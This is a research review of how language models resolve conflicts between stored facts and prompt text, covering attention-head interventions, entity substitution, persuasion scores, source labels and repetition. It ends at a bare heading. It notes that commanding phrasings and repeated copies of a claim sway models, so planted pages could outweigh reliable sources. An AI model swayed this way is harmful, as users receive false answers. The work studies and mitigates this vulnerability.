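If the prompt first states that Curie was born in Lisbon, the model can either recall "Warsaw" or copy "Lisbon". In 2023, Yu and colleagues studied such conflicts using countries' capitals and traced copying and recall to particular attention heads. In 2024, Jin and colleagues divided the influential heads into memory heads, which promote the stored answer, and context heads, which promote the one in the prompt. If this division holds, switching off the context heads should make the model rely on its memory.

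Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change with the prompt. When they gave a Gemma model a single false sentence about a country's capital, switching off any one of four influential heads raised the probability of the false answer by 11 to 18 percentage points, so all four had been suppressing that answer. When they gave it a coherent paragraph of false evidence instead, switching off two of the heads still raised the probability, by 4 and 8 points. Switching off the other two lowered it by 17 and 13 points, so those heads were now promoting the false answer.

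Interventions on several heads could also offset each other. With the false paragraph in place, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three together raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though each of the ten had raised it when switched off alone.

Li and colleagues explain how a single head could do both jobs with a simplified model of two layers, each with one head. The first layer marks every token with the token that came before it. The head in the second layer can then find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, which is copying, or read the name and produce its stored attribute, which is recall. It gives the stored answer if

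exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and copies from the prompt otherwise. C₁ and C₂ control how strongly the head attends to the copied word and to the name. C₃ and C₄ control how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the stored answer. The team proved that ordinary training can produce such a head in a further simplified setting. This shows that the two jobs can share a head, though not that every head in a large model works this way.

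The simplified model also suggests why switching off several heads can backfire. Without the first head, the second can no longer copy and recalls the stored fact instead. Both look like context heads when tested one at a time, but switching off both also stops the recall.

*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, comes closer to the older view. It used trained probes to follow information about entities through the layers and concluded that stored and contextual knowledge pass through distinct sets of heads. The two papers may disagree partly because they measured different things. A probe detects what information passes through a head, while switching the head off shows its total effect on the answer, including its influence on later layers. A head could carry information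 only from the prompt and still affect how later heads use stored facts. Li and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of what happens when somebody intervenes on a head, while the probes give better evidence of where the information came from.

### Bringing back the stored answer

Li and colleagues run the model twice on the same prompt to avoid the interference between heads. In the first run, they change nothing and record the outputs of a few selected heads. In the second, they add scaled copies of those outputs, strengthening some heads and weakening others. They call the method JuICE, for "Just Run Twice", and choose the heads with only four examples. The table shows how often two of the models gave the correct stored answer, averaged over six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders.

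| Model and intervention | No false statement | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 78% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, instructed to use its memory | 78% | 30% | 11% |
| Gemma, Jin's method of switching off heads | 61% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemma, JuICE | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| Llama 2, unchanged | 83% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2, instructed to use its memory | 83% | 55% | 20% |
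| Llama 2, Jin's method of switching off heads | 81% | 82% | 55% |
| Llama 2, JuICE | 82% | 83% | 83% |

With the false paragraph in the prompt, the models almost never gave the right answer, but after the team changed a few attention heads, they gave it nearly as often as they did without the paragraph. This is strong evidence that the paragraph overrides the stored fact without erasing it, at least in the base models the team tested, which had no conversational finetuning. It doesn't show that a model would recover the fact without such a change. Applying the method in the opposite direction made Gemma follow the prompt more often, raising its average score on five tests from 45 to 66 per cent.

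Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, intervened on the false answer in the prompt instead of on selected heads. They wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same false answer. For instance, the Antarctic ridge Elkhorn Ridge appears in one sentence as part of the Americas, while the other mentions the Americas only as a source of garden seeds. The first sentence invites copying and the second does not. Across 27 relations, the team averaged the model's vectors at the false answer for each kind of sentence and subtracted one average from the other:

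v = average(irrelevant sentence) − average(relevant sentence)

Adding *v* at the word "Lisbon" should make the claim about Curie look irrelevant to the question, and subtracting it should make an irrelevant mention look relevant. The team chose questions that each model could answer from memory but would answer falsely when given a misleading passage. With an authoritative false statement in the prompt, the models almost never gave the stored answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, adding 30 times *v* raised the share of stored answers to 66 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, but only to 25 per cent in the smaller OLMo 2 1B.

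Inducing copying took a much weaker intervention. Subtracting three times *v* made the models copy from vague passages that they would not normally use, with little loss of fluency. The subtraction worked at the false answer, at the subject's name or at the last token of the prompt. The team could restore recall only by intervening at the false answer, and the text often became less fluent. Interventions at the name or the last token reduced copying without restoring the right answer. Inducing copying did not succeed more often than inducing recall, despite the paper's subtitle, "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall". On PopQA, the success rate for copying peaked at 34 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, about half the figure for recall.

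The most informative part of this experiment is that the intervention was made at the false answer. Later layers then attended less to that word and more to the subject's name, and the stored answer overtook the false one. So attention to the false answer is part of what keeps the model from giving the stored one. The experiment is weaker evidence about how a model selects an answer without intervention, because the change was extreme, at 30 times the average difference, and the prompts told the models to copy an answer from the passage if they found one.

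Disrupting the copying does not always bring the stored answer back. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) took the 5 per cent of directions in a model's vectors that have the least direct effect on its choice of the next word, and shuffled this part of the vectors among a prompt's tokens in layers 20 to 23. As a control, they shuffled other directions, chosen to do equal damage to the model's general ability to predict text. They checked whether the model preferred the expected answer to an alternative on each question. In the conflict test NQ-Swap, the expected answer was the false one from the passage; in a recall test about cities, which had no passage, it was the true one.

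| Model and test | Unchanged | Control | Low-effect directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, conflict with a passage | 88% | 81% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, recall about cities | 100% | 83% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, conflict with a passage | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall about cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Qwen3-8B, the shuffle severely impaired use of the passage but barely affected recall, whereas the control did more harm to recall, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The same directions also matter for plain copying. When Qwen3-8B read a string of random tokens twice in a row, exchanging these components between strings reduced its accuracy on the repetition almost to zero. The effects were milder in Llama, which may depend less on these directions. The recall tests were yes-or-no questions without a passage, and good scores on them do not guarantee that a model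 can recall a fact when it has conflicting information.

Kuleshova and colleagues checked this by adding a third answer to the conflict questions, a plausible entity that was not in the passage and was not the stored answer. The shuffle made the third answer and the stored answer more likely by almost the same amount. If the Curie prompt behaved the same way, weakening the copying of "Lisbon" would make "Warsaw" and "Vienna" more likely by about the same amount.

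## When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

People who use a chatbot can only change the text it receives and cannot switch off its attention heads. Experiments that vary this text therefore show when a false claim overrides a stored fact in ordinary use.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

Many of these experiments use entity substitution, a method that Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software replaces the correct answer to a question with another entity throughout a passage.

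One test question is who the United States fought in the First World War. The original passage says that the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and the altered passage replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", while one that answers "Germany" is relying on what it learned in training. Because the rest of the passage stays the same, a well-informed reader could notice the swap.

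Experimenters choose a replacement based on what they want to test. For a question about who meets people at the gates of heaven, the team replaced Saint Peter with another person, the fashion designer Mary Quant, and with an organization, the United Nations. They also tried "Simon Peter", another name for the same saint, which creates no conflict.

To score a model, the team took the questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage and calculated

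memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer for 20 of 100 altered passages, the substitute for 50 and something else for 30. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29 per cent. The ratio excludes the other 30 answers, even though all of them may be wrong.

The team tested T5, a Google model that they had finetuned on a question set called Natural Questions. The ratio was 29.5 per cent on altered versions of questions from the finetuning data, but only 1.5 per cent on questions whose answers had not appeared in that data. Much of the model's apparent reliance on memory therefore came from answers it had learned during finetuning.

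On questions like those in the finetuning, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15 per cent in the smallest T5 to at least 50 per cent in the largest. It was also higher when the finetuning passages had often lacked the answer, which presumably taught the model to ignore them. Adding altered passages to the finetuning cut the ratio from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent and raised accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers by 7 percentage points.

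The conflict sometimes produced an answer that was neither in the passage nor correct. When an altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". In a sample of 40 answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute, almost half were invented in this way. Some of the altered passages may simply have been confusing, as human readers picked out the expected answer in 82 per cent of altered passages, compared with 91 per cent of the originals.

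### How newer models differ from T5

According to *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Chen and colleagues extended the method to several passages at once in 2022. They found that models often named an entity from the passages even after the text had been edited so that it no longer supported that answer.

The models have changed more than the method. T5 had at most 11 billion weights, and Longpre's team trained it for a single task. Current chat models are general-purpose and extensively finetuned to follow instructions, and they usually accept a false statement in the prompt.

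Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five language models on 450 questions from PopQA. Each prompt contained one false sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter had directed a film actually directed by Gus Trikonis, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98 per cent, DeepSeek V3 96 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick 85 per cent. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so some of the false answers did not replace a fact the model had learned. But even on questions about the most popular subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 99 per cent of the time.

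Jeripity Venkata attributes the contrast with T5 to the quality of the evidence. A passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original entity, while a newly written one can be consistent throughout. Consistency matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a single bare sentence was enough to change these chat models' answers. The difference in training between T5 and the chat models probably matters more.

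### Persuasion and susceptibility

The memorisation ratio records only which answer a model gives. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores that also capture smaller shifts in probability. The persuasion score measures how far one context changes the probabilities of the answers to a question about an entity:

persuasion(c) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

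Here *c* is the context, *q* is the question, and the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. The baseline p(a | q) is the average probability of *a* across all contexts, weighted by how likely each context is. An entity's susceptibility score for a given question is the average persuasion score of the contexts, with the same weights.

Suppose the question about Curie's birthplace can appear in only two equally likely contexts and has only two possible answers, "Warsaw" and "Lisbon."

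| | Warsaw | Lisbon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.9 | 0.1 | persuasion 0.33 bits |
| Context B | 0.3 | 0.7 | persuasion 0.27 bits |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | susceptibility 0.30 bits |

With logarithms to base 2, which give a result in bits, the calculation is

A: 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33

B: 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.27

Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are in nats and are smaller than the same scores in bits. A context that leaves the average probabilities unchanged has a score of zero. If context A made "Warsaw" certain and context B made "Lisbon" certain, the susceptibility would be 1 bit.

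Context A made the correct answer more likely than average and context B made it less likely, but both scores are positive because they don't show the direction of the change. The baseline is the average across contexts, which can differ from the answer the model would give without any context. If every context gave Lisbon as the answer and raised its probability to 0.9, the average would also be 0.9 and every score would be zero, even though the model would no longer favor the correct answer. A low susceptibility score is therefore evidence of resistance only if the contexts make different claims.

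The team calculated the scores for 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. For each relation, they took 50 real and 50 invented entities and wrote 600 short contexts. Only six of these contexts mentioned any given entity, so its susceptibility score mostly reflects the influence of sentences about something else. For open questions, contexts that mentioned the entity were more persuasive than the others in at least 95 per cent of the relations.

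### Familiar names and confident answers

If a model's training data contains a lot about Curie, a false sentence about her should affect its answers less than one about an obscure chemist. Du and colleagues found some support for this by measuring susceptibility, which is how easily the prompt changes a model's answers about an entity. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its correct answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Susceptibility varied among rare entities but was rarely high for very common ones.

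In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu's experiment on capitals with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. They paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals to make 47,299 prompts. In 17 of the models, a false capital was clearly less effective for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The two largest Qwen3 models showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on enough text about every country, or that the word frequencies, taken from a general collection of text, may not match the models' training data.

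When the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question, the subject's popularity made little difference to the chat models Jeripity Venkata tested, except Llama. Popularity mattered much more, except for Gemini, when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then switched to the false answer for 95 per cent of the least popular third of subjects and 71 per cent of the most popular third. The figures were 85 and 54 per cent for Llama, and 96 and 95 per cent for Gemini.

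The design of the tests explains much of this disagreement. A model that accepts almost every false sentence cannot accept noticeably more of them for obscure subjects, so familiarity can have a visible effect only when something else leads the model to reject some. The range of subjects also matters. Even the least familiar country is fairly well known, while the PopQA subjects ranged from 27 to about 492,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

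Jeripity Venkata uses popularity as a stand-in for the model's certainty, but a popular subject can have obscure attributes. A more direct approach is to compare questions a model answered correctly without a document to those it got wrong. When a single message repeated Llama's earlier answer and then contradicted it, Llama accepted the false claim for 57 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly and 83 per cent of those it had got wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference, though three of them accepted nearly every claim in this version of the test.

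DynamicQA found that a fact's changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. In the PopQA experiment, how often editors had changed an entity's Wikidata record did not help predict resistance after controlling for popularity. The two results are compatible because DynamicQA included facts that change, whereas the PopQA questions were mostly about directors, authors and genres, which do not. The number of edits is also a crude measure, because it covers the entity's whole record, not just the fact in question.

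### The relation and the form of the question

When a prompt contains a false sentence about an entity, a model may keep its stored answer for one fact but not for another. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, on average, the 31 models they tested kept the stored answer for 58 per cent of questions about official languages, 30 per cent about capitals, 22 per cent about athletes' sports, 18 per cent about books' authors and 7 per cent about companies' founders and headquarters.

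Some of this variation reflects which facts the models had learned. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of the books' authors even without a false sentence, so the false sentence contradicted nothing they had learned. But models with at least 1.4 billion weights had learned 85 per cent or more of the capitals and official languages, so false sentences about these relations did conflict with learned facts. An experiment on a single relation can therefore make the same model look resistant to false sentences or easily misled by them, depending on the relation.

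The form of the question can matter even more. The team compared "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" with unfinished sentences such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". With the same false statement in the prompt, switching between these two forms made a difference of 95 percentage points in how often Qwen3-14B gave the answer it had learned in training.

Text between the claim and the question also affected the answers. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, about 100 words on plant cells raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, similar filler lowered the share, by up to 39 percentage points. In contrast, a coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim increased the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, typically by 19 points.

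### The wording of the claim

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) kept each false fact the same and varied how the user expressed it. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, replaced each answer with a false one and phrased each false fact in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements. They tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

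After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions. If the statement was that London is the capital of France, the model counted as accepting it only if it denied that Paris is the capital and confirmed that London is. A model that answered "yes" to every question was therefore not counted as persuaded.

The most persuasive forms included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, appeals to an authority and sentences in the tone adults use with small children. The least persuasive included statements with "might", reports of what somebody else believes and counterfactuals such as "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France".

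Low scores for the last group may mean that the model understood the sentences, not that it doubted them. Someone who reports a brother's belief has not claimed that it is true, and a counterfactual does not assert its second half, so the model can reasonably keep its stored answer. The effect of a command is harder to justify, since "remember" adds no evidence.

These rankings may not apply to open questions. In the 2024 experiments with Pythia, adding "definitely" to a claim made it more persuasive for most relations with yes-or-no questions, but for few with open questions. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues suspected that a word such as "definitely" directly raises the probability of "yes". The two-question test controls for a general preference for "yes", but it does not show which city a model would name in answer to an open question.

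The form of the question may also explain why two studies disagree about finetuning. Du, Kümpel and colleagues found that models finetuned to follow instructions generally accepted fewer false claims than the corresponding base models. Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent pattern. After instruction finetuning, the share of stored answers was 21 percentage points higher in Ministral but 13 points lower in Qwen3. Both teams tested Qwen3, but Du, Kümpel and colleagues asked for a "yes" or "no", while Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the answer itself. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same facts and models, so the disagreement could instead reflect a real difference between model families.

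Both teams, like Longpre's, found that larger models relied more on memory. But GPT-5.5 and Claude, which are presumably larger than any model in those comparisons, accepted nearly all the false sentences. The trend holds for models of up to about 30 billion weights, and later training can evidently outweigh it.

### Instructions and earlier answers

Explicit instructions changed the outcome most in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. In another version, the models were warned that the document might contain errors and told to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer with no instruction, after an earlier answer of their own, and with this warning.

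| Model | False claim alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini can therefore disregard a false sentence, but normally they do not. Popularity still mattered when the prompt included the warning. Claude, for example, then gave the false answer for 12 per cent of the least popular subjects and none of the most popular. Llama and DeepSeek often followed the document despite the warning. The last column covers only 100 questions, so small differences in it mean little.

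The figures for earlier answers should be read with more caution. Jeripity Venkata compared a conversation in which the model had actually answered first with a single message that began "You said" and quoted the same answer. GPT-5.5 accepted the false claim 84 per cent of the time in the conversation and 98 per cent of the time after the single message. The paper attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, but only the conversation contained the sentence "New source disagrees", which alerts the model to the conflict. Either the structure or that sentence could have lowered the acceptance rate.

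DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of these conversations, often by hedging, so its 53 per cent does not show that it usually kept its own answer.

### Reasoning from an updated fact

Accepting a new fact is of little use if the model does not apply it to related questions. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a test of whether models do this. One question is where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that still has Rishi Sunak as prime minister must replace him with Keir Starmer, then identify Starmer's wife and her birthplace.

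TRACK has 1,500 questions, divided equally among chains of facts from Wikidata, programming tasks and mathematics. Each question needs about four or five separate facts or steps. The team first asked a model about every fact ten times and counted the fact as known if the most common answer was correct. They then asked the full question with and without the facts the model lacked. These facts were true, unlike the claims in substitution experiments.

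The strictest score requires a correct final answer and reasoning that includes every necessary fact, as judged by another language model. The table gives this score without and with the missing facts.

| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 13% → 13% | 19% → 18% | 35% → 33% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10% → 78% | 27% → 28% | 69% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23% → 71% | 36% → 37% | 79% → 86% |

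On the Wikidata questions, the facts helped Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini enormously and Llama hardly at all. Even with them, Llama answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly but included every necessary fact for only 13 per cent. A correct answer can hide a wrong-entity error because, as Feng and colleagues explain, a model can reason about a former office-holder and still be right by coincidence, for instance if both leaders' spouses come from the same place.

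A model that failed to use one fact often failed at the steps that followed. Depending on the type of question, 8 to 15 per cent of all the facts were the first that a model failed to use, and another 8 to 32 per cent went unused after that. Irrelevant facts also lowered some models' scores. When the prompt combined the missing facts for all 500 Wikidata questions, the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 84 to 22 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter version from 78 to 52 per cent, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 71 per cent.

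The paper's abstract says that supplying updated facts can make performance worse than supplying none. When the team simply added the facts a model lacked to its prompt, however, every decline was small enough to be due to chance. The large declines came from more elaborate methods, and some of those declines may be due to the scoring. When the smallest Qwen3 model reasoned at length about the mathematics questions, its correct answers rose from 59 to 76 per cent, but its strict score fell from 48 to 7 per cent because it left out steps that the judge was checking for.

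TRACK also counts every fact that a model does not know as a conflict. A model may have an outdated belief about the prime minister, but it may have no belief about where the prime minister's wife was born. Low scores therefore reflect both resistance to new facts and ordinary difficulty in using them.

### Replacing every entity in a document

When only the answer in a passage is swapped, the model can still use what it has learned about everyone else mentioned there. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) instead replaced all the entities. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented people, places and organisations and altered dates and numbers. This gave them 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with 1,200 factual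 ones.

The changes had to preserve the document's logic. If an article reported 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Events stayed in the same order, and searches confirmed that the invented names did not belong to anything real. Fifteen people checked the material, which took about 200 hours.

To answer the questions, models had to find a stated fact, calculate a number, work out a date or duration, or draw some other inference. The document contained all the necessary information, so a model that relied only on the text should do about equally well on the original and fictitious versions. All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced entities. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on these questions fell by 7 percentage points. The largest drop for any type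 of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inferences that did not involve numbers or dates.

The errors do not suggest that the models failed because they recognised the Apollo article under its new names and recalled the real answers. When models failed on a fictitious document, they rarely gave the answer from the factual one. Some models also did worse on reasoning questions whose correct answer was the same in both versions, although these drops were smaller.

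Familiar names therefore seem to help models reason about a text, even when they do not supply the answer. Stored knowledge might make it easier to keep the people in a document apart or to notice that an intermediate result is implausible. Unfamiliar names could also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to memory, such as being split into more tokens. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In experiments on false claims, an invented entity is not a neutral substitute for a real one, because a model may make more mistakes about it even without conflicting information.

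### When the prompt should prevail

Tests that use entity substitution usually count the altered answer as correct. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) states that on its altered version of Natural Questions, an accurate model should disregard its stored answer. This rule suits questions about what a text says, but not questions of fact. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this for absurd replacements, where a model may have good reason to doubt the passage. When they replaced a number or date with a name or place, T5 kept the original answer at least 83 per cent of the time on questions like those in its finetuning.

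A conflict alone is not enough to determine whether the prompt is right. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Spain beating Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. This news contradicts an older model's weights, as the Lisbon sentence does, and neither statement comes with evidence.

Feng and colleagues included only true updates in TRACK, so a high score is ambiguous. They note that a model that readily reasons from supplied facts could be more vulnerable to malicious instructions and misinformation in its prompt.

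An instruction can resolve the conflict when the user knows which source to trust, but it is less reliable when the prompt contains a plausible falsehood. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2 answered 89 per cent of questions correctly on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but only 34 per cent when the prompt also contained a highly plausible false passage. Most users give no such instruction, so the model has to judge whether the fact could have changed since its training and whether the source of the claim is credible.

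## How source labels and repetition decide between conflicting documents

A search may return two pages about Marie Curie, one giving her birthplace as Warsaw and the other as Lisbon, and the prompt may label each page with its source. These labels are useful evidence, because a national archive is a better source for a birthplace than an anonymous social media account. But a label is only text, and its influence on the answer may have little to do with the source's reliability.

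### Invented people and invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) uses fictional people and fictional sources because what a model has learned about real ones could affect which document it follows. For example, a model has already learned Curie's birthplace, and it may have learned about the politics and readers of real newspapers.

The researchers started with 373 entities from NeoQA, an existing collection of invented news events, and changed one attribute at a time. Software shifted most numbers by up to 20 per cent and exact dates by up to a year. Language models suggested alternatives for attributes such as professions, and one researcher checked every change. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. With no sources named, the models chose the altered value 49 to 54 per cent of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

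One pair of tables describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner. The tables agree on her height, education and eye colour, but one gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. Each table's heading can attribute it to a government agency such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a newspaper, a private individual or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model has to choose one of the dates. Because the information is in tables, differences in writing style don't affect the choice.

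### Measuring a source preference

Many models favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of its source. The team therefore showed every pair in both orders and compared the answers with and without source labels:

source preference = p(answer | sources named) − p(answer | no sources named)

Suppose the registry gives 1986 and a social media user gives 1987. These invented figures show the probability of the answer "1986" for a model that favours the first table:

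| Position of the 1986 table | No sources named | Sources named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
| Second | 36% | 54% | +18 points |

The average change is 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. The model's bias towards the first table affects both columns, so subtracting one from the other largely removes it. But a model that almost always picks the first table can show little preference for a source. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, so the method probably underestimates these preferences.

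### The ranking of sources

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had 3 to 72 billion weights, and none is a leading model today. All 13 favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. When the team combined the models' rankings like ballots, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. The combined ranking stayed the same when the team reworded the instructions, changed the answer labels or drew less attention to the sources.

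All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. To check whether the models were simply responding to large numbers, the team presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

The team also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the model's direct answers favoured the same source as it did when resolving conflicts, but more strongly. In 38, they showed a significant preference for the other source. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older people when resolving conflicts, but rated older people as more credible. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore an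 unreliable way to predict which document it will follow.

Nothing in the unlabelled tables settles Sarah Kim's date of birth, so a cautious model should abstain. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 3 per cent or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59 per cent, which fell to 46 per cent when the tables had source labels. For most models, the labels made little difference to the probability of abstaining. The models still preferred some sources to others when this option was available, and 11 of them ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as without it.

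### Copies and independent witnesses

If two social media users contradict a government registry, their agreement might be evidence that the registry is wrong. But the prompt then usually contains their claim twice, and a model might be responding to the repetition and not to the number of people. Schuster and colleagues separated these effects by changing how the prompt presented the social media version, while a single table gave the government's:

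| Social media version | Average shift in source preference | Version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points | Social media |

The shift is the change from the same comparison with one table on each side. Repeating one user's table reversed the ranking, even though it added no evidence. Attributing the copy to another user added only about 4 points. Naming two users above a single table had little effect. Repetition also led most models to favour unsourced tables over sourced ones.

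Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the illusory truth effect. People tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. When a model answers from search results, repetition could let several websites that copy one mistaken biography of Curie outweigh an archive, and anyone able to plant pages could create the copies on purpose.

The experiment does not show how models treat independent sources. The two users supplied identical tables, so one could have copied the other. If two people described Sarah Kim in different words but gave the same date of birth, their agreement would be better evidence, and a model might respond to it differently.

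Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was an exception.

### Training a model to disregard copies

The team had more success with finetuning, which it tried on Gemma 3 4B. An unchanged copy of the model, called the teacher, reads a prompt without repetition. The copy in training, called the student, reads the same prompt both with and without a repeated table. Training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's by reducing

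loss = 0.2 · KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 · KL(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition)

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities depart from the teacher's. The larger weight is on ignoring the repetition, and the smaller one preserves the model's existing source preferences.

The finetuning prompts used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test prompts used government agencies and social media users. Together with an instruction to assess the sources, the finetuning cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in conflicts between a government agency and a social media user. In conflicts between a government agency and a table without a source, it cut the effect from 45.9 to 9.6 points, but the model's original preference for the agency also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

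The method may have another drawback. Before finetuning, naming two users above a single table hardly influenced the model. Afterward, the model treated two users in separate tables more like that case. This is sensible if the users copied each other, but it could lead the model to undervalue real corroboration. The method also preserves whatever source preferences the model started with, including bad ones.

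### A document against a user

Chatbots often receive claims from both the user and a document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of these two sources with the influence of the model's own knowledge. They tested 27 models or model versions from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and mathematics. Each question came in 13 versions: one with no claim, four with a right or wrong claim from either the user or a document, and eight with claims from both, in either order.

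The team then estimated how much each source raised the odds of a correct answer (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, a correct claim from the user multiplied the odds by about 8 and one from a document by about 11. If the model had already answered correctly without any claims, its odds were about 70 times higher. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. In the Llama family, the original models gave users more weight on average, while the models finetuned to follow instructions gave documents more.

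The difference in how models treated documents and users was small compared with their general willingness to accept what they read. On average, models kept a correct answer only 31 per cent of the time when a document contradicted it and 41 per cent when a user did. When their answer was wrong, they accepted a document's correction 90 per cent of the time and a user's 87 per cent. The advantage of documents almost disappeared when the team replaced its simple statements of the answer with claims written to fit the question. Natural wording and relevance to the question therefore seem to matter more than the source label, although none of these questions tested facts about named entities.

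Li, Chu and colleagues also finetuned Qwen3 8B on all 13 versions. Its accuracy rose from 11 to 52 per cent when the prompt contained wrong claims, but fell from 97 to 90 per cent when the claims were correct, because the model had also become less likely to accept corrections.

### Facts with well-known neighbours

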